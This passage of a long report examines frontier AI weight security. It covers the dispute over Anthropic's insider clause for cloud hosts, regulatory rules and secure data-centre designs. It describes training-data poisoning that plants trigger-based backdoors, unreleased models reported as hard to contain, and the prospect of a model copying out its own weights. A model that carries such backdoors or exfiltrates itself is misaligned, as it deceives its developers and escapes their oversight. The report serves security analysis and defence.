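3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give its espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

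If all four are true, Anthropic was not highly protected against a group it had promised to resist.

Habryka thought a theft was unlikely. He saw about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of this kind of work, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. That year has passed, apparently without any public report of an attempt. This is only weak evidence against his view, since he expected no attempt and a successful theft might remain secret.

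He gave an example of how the incentives could change. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's market value depended on having the best AI model, and that stealing Claude's weights would raise the company's chance of having it by ten percentage points. The expected gain would be 0.3 × 0.1, or 3% of Microsoft's value. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the theft would pay off on average as long as getting caught cost Microsoft less than 30% of its value.

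The example leaves out the risk that executives go to prison, which a higher share price does not make up for. Habryka answered that companies have committed serious crimes for less, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

But Habryka's case against Anthropic does not depend on whether Amazon, Google or Microsoft would attack, because Anthropic's policy promised protection against all corporate espionage teams, whether or not they seemed motivated. Habryka thought that Anthropic's decision to use these clouds was reasonable and that its security promises had long been unrealistically ambitious. He mainly wanted to know whether people could rely on the policy to predict what Anthropic would do.

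### Anthropic's replies

Two Anthropic employees replied publicly to Habryka. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss particular partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added briefly that the change of 14 May dealt with his concerns.

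Holden Karnofsky argued that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because of that change. He also found it implausible, because he doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft unless AI became far more capable. At this level of capability, he was mainly concerned that individuals or small terrorist groups would get an unguarded model, and he thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough to contain that risk.

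These replies are compatible, but together they commit Anthropic to less than Clinton's first answer seems to. Anthropic can apply ASL-3 to every cloud and still not protect the weights from everyone who works there, because ASL-3 does not require protection against some people. Whether a host's staff are among them depends on what "insider" means.

### Does a cloud company's employee count as an insider?

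Habryka read "insiders" as Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He and the people he asked had assumed that the May change exempted perhaps 50 to 100 people. He estimated that it would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 if it also covered people at the hosts who had access to the machines.

Karnofsky thought that people at partner companies could be insiders too. He cited guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff. But he rejected the estimate of thousands of insiders, because he meant only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he expected most of them to work at Anthropic.

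The two estimates therefore count different groups. A technician who can open a server cabinet has access to a system that processes weights but no permission to read them. Anthropic's footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which suggests it means the larger group. Karnofsky said he did not know why Anthropic worded it that way.

He later clarified that he considered partner companies' employees to be in scope if they have physical access, but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he was not responsible for that judgement and did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

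| Person at a cloud company | Habryka's reading | Karnofsky's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with authorised access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope |
| Technician with physical access only | In scope | In scope |
| Executive who orders a theft | In scope | Out of scope in the first reply; less clear after the clarification |

The clarification brought the two sides closer on what Anthropic had promised, but they still disagreed about whether Anthropic could keep the promise. If the promise covers technicians with physical access, Anthropic complies only if such a technician is very unlikely to steal the weights, even with a manager's help.

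Habryka's reading fits the policy's text better. The footnote defining the two kinds of insider is attached to the words "internal employees" and doesn't mention other companies. Anthropic's list of attack methods also puts attacks on cloud providers under supply chain attacks, not insider threats. But Anthropic requires its partners to protect against insiders, which makes sense only if partners can have insiders of their own.

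Anthropic might have had a better defence in another part of the policy, which excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Google could plausibly be one of the ten, because its Project Zero team looks for unknown software flaws. Habryka rejected this defence in advance, arguing that a company with physical access would not need a new kind of attack, and that if Amazon and Google qualified, the list would be much longer than ten. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on this defence.

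Under Karnofsky's reading, each cloud company Anthropic adds may bring more people with authorised access, and the policy would not require protection against any of them. The promise would get weaker as the number of hosts grew, even if its wording stayed the same. Habryka's reading avoids this problem but leaves Anthropic with a promise it may be unable to keep.

### Which premises rest on public evidence?

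The first premise has good support, since Anthropic's policy explicitly names corporate espionage teams. People disagree only about the exceptions.

Habryka's second claim was right about Amazon and probably about Google, but wrong about Microsoft. He wrote on the day Microsoft announced that it would sell Claude, and assumed that its data centres already held the weights. He also judged how widely the weights had spread from the long list of regions that offered Claude, which can overstate the spread. These mistakes do not refute his argument, because it only requires that one ordinary data centre hold the weights.

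There is less evidence for the third. An executive could probably arrange access to the company's own buildings, though someone might report it. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof access logs in them, and nobody has published evidence either way.

The fourth premise is the most uncertain. Another participant replied that AWS's Nitro System keeps AWS staff out, but it may not withstand a physical attack. No one has publicly demonstrated extracting a frontier model's weights from Trainium chips or TPUs. Habryka also cited the paper on confidential inference that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs. Because it recommends measures that most data centres lack, he inferred that Anthropic's hosts lack them too. That is only a guess, though a reasonable one.

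Public evidence therefore does not establish whether Anthropic complied with its policy. To find out, an auditor would need to see the contracts, the lists of people with access and the results of physical security tests at each host.

### What Anthropic's current policy changes

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer. Anthropic rewrote it completely in February 2026 but did not resolve the question. Under Version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It adds that the details may change and that it cannot make guarantees, because attackers keep adapting.

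The new policy does not define "insider" and has no clause on weights in third-party environments, though the old clause may still apply as part of the ASL-3 protections. The new policy does require the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out, to review major contracts such as deployment partnerships. The officer is therefore responsible for spotting any cloud contract that conflicts with Anthropic's safety promises, but the public does not see the results of these reviews.

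Anthropic now describes its security in risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The February 2026 report still includes corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 should stop, and still excludes anyone who can get access to systems that process weights. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a model that requires ASL-3 protections and is sold through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure. The report does not specify whether the insiders in its definition must work for Anthropic.

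Anthropic has changed its explanation for excluding sophisticated insiders from its security promises. In May 2025, it argued that its models did not warrant protection against such insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them requires investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The first explanation gets weaker as models become more dangerous, while the second remains true until Anthropic improves its security.

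Some of the ten controls in the February report are also hard to reconcile with a marketplace like Bedrock. For example, one control allows only approved devices managed by Anthropic to log in to systems that contain weights. This can't be literally true of Bedrock's deployment accounts, which AWS runs and Anthropic cannot enter. AWS may have an equivalent rule for its own devices, but the report describes Anthropic's controls, and readers have to guess how far they apply elsewhere.

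Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) keeps the same limits on what ASL-3 covers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review on ai.rud.is. Anthropic acknowledges that it does not meet the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states, and says no other frontier developer does. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies in maturity. This is the closest Anthropic has come to saying publicly that some of its hosts are less secure than others, though it does not name them.

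The August report also predicts that thieves will have more reason to steal the weights as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse Claude or copy it through ordinary queries. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out the caveats on six of its ten controls without identifying the six. Any of these caveats could concern the clouds.

### Anthropic's recommendations for more capable models

For more capable models, the policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. It expects this to mean security of roughly SL4. It also recommends that developers be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

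In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its amended stock market filing that it had reached this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. But it has not promised to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan for this stage includes ambitious security research projects and much closer monitoring of its internal AI development, but no commitment to reach SL4.

One recommendation is a credible safety regime for the whole industry, under which developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. The cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop their own models, so such a regime could allow Anthropic to stop counting them as potential thieves. That would resolve Habryka's complaint about corporate espionage, but a spy or criminal could still get in through one of them.

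Anthropic must also have an independent organisation examine a risk report if the report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has redacted information that readers would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, called the capability threshold "a very high bar". Now that Anthropic has reached it, reviewers may get to see how each cloud protects Claude, because the policy allows far fewer redactions in their copy than in the public one. They could then tell the public whether Anthropic's conclusions seem sound without publishing the details.

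### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have similar voluntary policies, but these appear to lack an equivalent of Anthropic's clause on third-party environments. Both companies may have added to these policies since the 2025 versions described here.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and hacking. The controls include layered defences, restricted access, checks on suppliers and independent audits. Some of these could apply to cloud companies, which are suppliers, but the framework does not specify what Microsoft or Amazon must do before receiving a model's weights. In one respect, this omission matters more for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because Microsoft is licensed to use OpenAI's models as well as serve them.

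Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, and up to SL4 for those that could automate AI research. Google runs its own cloud, so it has less need for rules about hosts. The main gap is Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, where the weights are stored on a customer's premises. The framework does not specify whether the recommended level applies there.

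Anthropic's security promises have attracted more criticism than OpenAI's or Google's, partly because they are more specific. Habryka could name a clause that he thought Anthropic had broken, but a critic would struggle to find a comparable clause in the other two companies' promises.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply. They must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code, and the Commission can fine them from August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code.

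Each developer that signs the code must set a "security goal" that names the attackers its protections should stop. These must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. The developer still has a lot of freedom in setting the goal, and it is unclear whether the Commission would accept one that left out the insiders with the most access.

The code is much clearer about which copies it covers. Developers must protect a model's weights until they release them for public download or securely delete them. The duty continues after a model goes on sale, so it covers the copies on Bedrock, including old ones that nobody has deleted. The requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

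The code also lists specific measures, and a developer that does not use one must achieve the same aim in another way. Several are directly relevant to the clouds:

- Keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- Encrypt the weights in storage and in transit.
- Use confidential computing, where appropriate, while the model is running.
- Allow only necessary staff into data centres, and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices.

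A developer cannot do all of this alone when a cloud company runs the service. For example, Anthropic would need AWS's records to know which machines hold Claude. The code therefore gives developers a reason to demand such information in their contracts, but they remain responsible if the host refuses. Developers report their security measures to the Commission's AI Office, so regulators may know answers that the public cannot find out.

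Hosts have separate duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive. Large cloud companies must manage cybersecurity risks and send national authorities a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. These rules protect cloud services in general but do not set a level of security for AI weights.

### SB 53 and "unreleased" weights

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large frontier developer is a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

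The word "unreleased" could leave a large gap in the requirement. If a model counts as released once customers can use it, the requirement covers only models still in training or internal use, which sit mostly in training clusters and on other systems that serve only the developer's staff. It would not cover the copies on Bedrock, Foundry and Vertex AI.

However, "unreleased" weights in the law are probably those that the developer has not published. SB 53 has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others, so lawmakers could have written "undeployed models" if they had meant the narrower group. The requirement also concerns the release of weights, which customers who use Claude through Bedrock never receive. On this reading, Claude's weights are still unreleased and the law covers them wherever they are. The EU code's list of measures also refers to "unreleased" weights,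 and the duty under that code clearly lasts until the weights are published or deleted.

SB 53 covers both internal and external parties, so it applies to an AWS technician whether or not the technician counts as an insider. But the law requires developers only to describe their approach and comply with it. A developer would not break the law by stating that its framework does not protect against a host's executives. Anthropic states in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses its duties under SB 53 in separate documents.

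Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a spy had copied its model from a cloud data centre would not have to report the theft under that heading if no one was hurt or killed. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model.

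California's SB 53 applies to a cloud company only as a developer of its own models, so it gives the state no direct way to penalise AWS if AWS loses Claude's weights.

### New US standards due in January 2027

The US government is also relying on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could require developers to show who has access to their weights at each host, and the auditors could check this. But Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the three largest clouds that sell frontier models, are not among the six companies.

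## What does a secure training cluster still protect?

A secure training cluster would protect everything the developer never sends to a serving site, even if a thief could easily take weights from that site. This includes unreleased models and the code and data for building new ones. Security at the cluster also makes it harder to tamper with a model during training. The value of this protection depends largely on how far the developer's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells, and how long they stay internal.

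### What only the training cluster holds

To serve a model, a cloud company needs the finished weights and the software that runs them. The training cluster and the research systems connected to it normally hold several other things worth stealing.

| Asset | What a thief gains |
|---|---|
| Finished models that the developer has not released | Abilities that nobody outside can buy yet |
| Intermediate checkpoints | A partly trained model, sometimes almost as good as the final one |
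| Versions without safety training | A model that complies with any request |
| Large models kept for teaching smaller ones | Abilities that the developer may never sell |
| Training code and methods | A head start on building new models |
| Training data | Examples and exercises that were expensive to make |

Unreleased models are probably the most valuable of these to a thief with enough chips to run them. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that before its general release, GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" and let OpenAI bring some plans forward by about six months (quoted in Liberty, *Living One Model Ahead*, 2026). Sottiaux had an interest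 in praising a new product, but a rival with a stolen copy could have expected some of the same benefit.

The developer may also find it hard to judge how serious such a theft is. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that it is especially hard to assess what the newest unreleased models can do and how much harm someone could cause with a stolen copy.

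Long training runs often fail, so the training software regularly saves the weights as checkpoints from which engineers can resume. An early checkpoint is worth little, but one from the final weeks may be nearly as capable as the finished model. A run can also leave many checkpoints, and staff may guard the old ones less carefully.

According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), developers often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally. These versions comply with any request. Stealing one would save a thief some work, but perhaps not much, because a thief can remove the safety training from stolen weights, as Thiergart noted in her 2025 talk. Securing the helpful-only version therefore achieves little if the ordinary version is easy to steal elsewhere.

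A developer can also keep its largest model to itself and use it to train smaller, cheaper ones for sale. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to do this, because large models are expensive to serve and rivals could copy them by querying them. In that case, someone who stole weights from a serving site would get only the smaller model.

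Training data varies in value. Anyone can collect text from the public web, so a thief gains little by copying it. Data that a developer makes or commissions, such as answers written by experts, is much harder to replace.

### Why ideas leak differently from weights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's five security levels from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs about three times as much computing power to build an equally good model.

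Stolen weights give a thief one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. Someone who stole this method before its publication could have made any language model they trained much more useful, but they would have needed their own chips, data and skilled engineers. Stolen methods are therefore most useful to states and large companies.

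Methods are also much easier to leak than terabytes of weights, because an important method may take only a few sentences to explain. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, a central part of modern language models, could leak through a conversation at a party.

This is why RAND's recommendations for protecting insights focus on people. The study lists 44 ways to steal insights, most of them carried over from the earlier study of weights. The six new ones include drawing information out of employees in conversation, learning it from former employees and reading it off someone's screen. The experts considered human intelligence (spying through people) the most serious category. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

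The other main defence is to divide the research into compartments, so that no single person knows all of it. The rules get stricter at each level:

- At level 2, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, the developer formally defines the compartments, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and even administrators of one cannot open files in another.
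- At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and all work on these insights takes place at approved sites. Staff may even have to live there.

Such rules would be hard on AI researchers, who often combine ideas from several areas. Thiergart argued that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts in RAND's study mostly agreed that strong measures work and are expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection is worth the cost.

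A secure cluster therefore protects methods less well than it protects unreleased weights. It can protect the training code stored there, but not what researchers remember or discuss elsewhere. Some methods also have to leave the cluster when a model goes on sale. If the host runs the model, it needs the serving software, which includes techniques for running the model faster. The weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. But the developer can withhold the training methods, which the host does not need to serve the model.

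### Sabotage during training

An attacker who reaches the training cluster might want to change the model rather than steal it. Suppose the attacker adds examples to the training data that teach a coding model to write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain bank. If the developer doesn't notice, every copy of the finished weights will have this flaw, in every region and on every cloud. The next model may also have the flaw if the developer uses the current one to write training data.

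Tampering at a single serving site affects only the users whose requests go there, and it is easier to detect and repair than sabotage during training. The host can compare a fingerprint of the weights with that of the original file and load a clean copy if they differ. This check can't detect sabotage during training, because the original file has the same flaw, and the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work. An attacker who controls the software shared by many serving sites could also do widespread damage, but the developer would still have a clean set of weights.

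Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an attacker could combine sabotage with theft by planting training data that makes the finished model collect or leak the developer's research when it receives a certain trigger. Security staff at frontier developers told them this was a growing concern.

Thiergart thinks that sabotage will become more important as AI takes over more AI research. She argues that a country that has caught up has less reason to steal its rival's model but more reason to slow the rival down. If progress is very fast at that point, a developer delayed by a few weeks might lose its lead for good. Hidden sabotage could also gradually waste the developer's computing power. She bases her argument on these incentives and gives no example of such an attack on a frontier developer.

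Guards and locked doors at the cluster cannot prevent all sabotage, because much of the data and software comes from outside. An attacker can publish harmful text on a website and wait for the developer to collect it, or hide malicious code in a free software package. The experts in RAND's study thought attackers at every level could carry out such attacks on software. The developer therefore has to check the data and software entering a secure cluster, as well as what leaves it.

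### How much of a thief's advantage can the cluster deny?

Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0 and releases it in month 4, and freely available models match it in month 12. A thief who takes the weights from the training cluster in month 0 has a model better than anything available for free for 12 months. If the cluster is secure but the serving sites are unprotected, the thief has to wait until month 4 and gets at most eight months. Securing the cluster therefore takes away four of the 12 months, or a third of the thief's advantage.

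If the developer never releases the model, there is no serving site to steal it from. The secure cluster then prevents a thief from gaining any advantage from having the model, as long as the weights are stored nowhere else.

The general rule is to divide the time before release by the total time until free models catch up. The resulting share is larger when free models catch up quickly after release.

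The share of months can understate what a secure cluster protects, however, because some months matter more than others. Before a model's release, a thief would have abilities that defenders outside the company lack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisations in Project Glasswing, which had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. If someone had stolen the model before the programme began, these defenders would have lost their head start on attackers.

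### How quickly do freely available models catch up?

In practice, the freely available models are "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. They now seem to catch up with the best public closed models faster than in the example, where it took eight months from release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared release dates using an index of test scores. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on this index 64 days after that model's release. Other leading open-weight models were about two to six months behind when they came out.

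Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Hacking abilities seem to take a little longer to spread. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry put this lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

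These figures may make open-weight models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

All these lags start at a closed model's public release. A thief who steals the model earlier also gains the time between the theft and the release. Outsiders rarely know how long a company has a model before releasing it, but OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. The next table combines different periods before release with the range of lags.

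| Finished to released | Released to matched | Advantage from theft at month 0 | Share that a secure cluster denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 33% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 43% |
| 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 5 months | 20% |
| Never released | Not applicable | Until free models match it | 100% |

### The gap between internal and public models

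The last row of the table may be becoming more important. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release the strongest models, and some people inside and outside the companies are discussing whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

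The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not give the gap in months or test scores. But some of the unreleased models' results are public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

If developers do keep such models internal, cluster security matters much more for them than for a model that goes on sale after a month. Anthropic seems to treat security as a reason to wait. According to Mills, a spokesperson said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

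The cluster may also have to contain the model itself. Mills's sources said the most advanced models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in some internal tests. Thiergart argues that security teams should treat such models as a new kind of insider that might try to copy its own weights out of the data centre. She thinks strong containment could gain time but would not hold a vastly superhuman AI forever.

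### What if released models are already dangerous enough?

The timing example measures a thief's lead over everyone else, but a criminal or terrorist may only need a model that can do a particular job. If a model already on sale can do that job, protecting a better one in the training cluster does not prevent the harm.

This is a serious objection for hacking. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which both models broke into a simulated, well-defended network in every completed run, without human help. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so an ordinary customer should not get the same results, but a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards too. GPT-6 Astra has been sold through Amazon Bedrock since September.

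Open-weight models do not yet seem to offer the same ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, but neither completed AISI's hardest one. For now, a hacker who stole Astra from a serving site would gain an ability they could not get by downloading an open-weight model.

Attackers don't need stolen weights for less demanding attacks, because they can use open-weight models. The Chinese company Z.ai released one such model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing power, using security fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet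 delivered to users. In Fasano and colleagues' tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

A secure cluster can still delay the first theft of a dangerous model until the developer releases it. In the timing example, this delay gives defenders four months to prepare. After release, protection depends on the serving sites until open-weight models catch up.

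### Internal models on a cloud company's machines

"Internal" describes who may use a model, not where it runs. A developer may run an unreleased model on machines rented from a hyperscaler, and Microsoft may still have rights to some of OpenAI's internal models.

Internal use can also require a lot of computing power. According to Liberty, by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A developer that wants to use its newest model this heavily may run it wherever it has spare chips, including outside the secure cluster.

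Even so, an unreleased model on rented machines is usually easier to protect than one on a marketplace. The developer can choose a few sites, keep outside customers off them and run the software itself. But the developer gets the full benefit in the timing example only if every site that holds the unreleased weights is as secure as the training cluster.

Internal use also creates risks inside the cluster. An internal AI system may have permission to run code on the company's servers or change its production systems, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out. An attacker who took over such a system could use it to reach the training code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that internal coding assistants can reveal information from one research compartment to people who should not see it.

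### Pressure to release models sooner

A developer cannot charge outside customers for a model before releasing it, so keeping the weights only on the cluster costs the developer money. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. If competition cuts the period before release from four months to one, and open-weight models still take eight months after release to catch up, the share of the advantage that a secure cluster denies to a thief falls from a third to a ninth.

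Some proposals for making AI safer could also shorten this period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days first. Patel argues that wide use would help developers find and fix problems with a model's behaviour. But the rule would also give developers a reason to put the model's weights on serving sites as soon as possible.

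Developers also have other incentives to use models internally for longer. A model that speeds up research may be worth more to its developer as a secret than as a product. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release. OpenAI also told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

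## Can serving be made as secure as training?

Engineers could probably make a serving-only site as secure as the best training cluster. Serving is in some ways easier to secure, because a serving site can run one program on one set of weights for months, while researchers at a training cluster keep running new code and bringing in new data. But customers expect a marketplace like Amazon Bedrock to take requests from the internet at any hour, answer within seconds and add machines when demand grows, and the most secure designs give up much of this.

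### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built site for running trained models. The site is meant to reach SL5, the security level that should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The design divides the site into partitions, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes, which are hardware that carries data in only one direction, connect the partitions. One example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A hacker cannot reverse a data diode by changing the software. RAND also wants mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between partitions work as intended.

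Hackers who get in through an ordinary network connection can usually send data out the same way. A site with diodes needs separate links for requests and answers, so a request might travel like this:

1. An outer partition receives the request and converts it to a simple, fixed format.
2. A one-way link carries the request to the partition that holds the weights.
3. The model writes an answer.
4. Another one-way link carries the answer to a partition that checks its form and length, and then sends it to the user.

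A link that can carry answers can also carry pieces of the weights, so the diodes alone do not keep the weights in. The site also needs checks on what leaves and a limit on how fast it can leave.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Comer (RAND) and Young, reaches similar conclusions about protecting an AI data centre from a hostile state. They listed every step in running such a site, cut the steps and features it could do without, and then defined how the remaining parts must behave. The table compares their choices with what a marketplace normally needs.

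| Design question | Comer and Young's choice | What a marketplace needs |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays | Answers within seconds, at any hour |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Frequent updates and internet access |
| Type of system | Custom-built for one purpose | Machines that suit many customers |
| Deliveries | Restricted | A steady supply of new and replacement parts |
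| People on site | As few as possible | Technicians to install and repair machines |

Comer and Young also concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". If they are right, hyperscalers will struggle to reach SL5 in their ordinary regions, which are general-purpose data centres with added controls. But Comer and Young give no test results to support their conclusion, and they were presenting a design method they favour.

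RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for many uses. A coding agent, for example, may search the web, run tests and read a customer's files dozens of times during one task, and each exchange would have to cross the site's boundary. With fixed software, the operator can't quickly add a feature or switch to a faster way of running the model. If few people are allowed to enter, broken chips may have to wait for repair.

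RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency has a limited number of known users, many of whom already work on closed networks. It may accept a slower, less convenient service if that keeps a hostile state from stealing the model, changing it or reading the requests. A company that sells a model to millions of people cannot ask its customers to accept such a service.

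RAND says that builders could start now with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the design has not yet been proven in practice. In 2025, Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposed starting with small pilot sites that serve models but do not do the main part of training. These could also be "emergency" sites for a model that is found only after training to need strong protection. Moving a model to such a site would not help if someone had already stolen it, or if the developer left copies on the old serving machines.

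Nevo estimated that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thought companies were unlikely to build even one highly secure data centre without US government support. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the government should treat the security of AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a business decision for the companies.

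### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a draft list of requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The goal is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

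The standard puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas each within a single building. Everything that needs direct access to the weights, including training and serving, runs in these enclaves, and only approved and signed code is allowed there. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Researchers can try out unreviewed code on that network, outside the enclaves.

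The requirements go far beyond those of a normal data centre:

- **Buildings:** Secure areas have no wireless devices and, where safety rules allow, no windows. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Racks that process the weights have shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.
- **Chips:** AI chips must keep the weights private even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. They must also encrypt data that travels between them and resist physical tampering.
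- **Staff:** Every job has one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. The developer screens them again every 13 months.

Many of these requirements take years to meet. Chip makers have to include the security features before they finish a design, and builders can't easily add shielding to a finished data centre. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some protections. IAPS, a US research organisation, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states. The US standards agency, NIST, published a draft in July that covers serving as well as training, but its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) offers only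 basic recommendations.

The standard does not provide a way to secure a public marketplace. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer to gain more from using its models internally than from selling access. The network they describe prohibits outside connections and has no publicly accessible parts, so Bedrock in its current form could not meet the standard.

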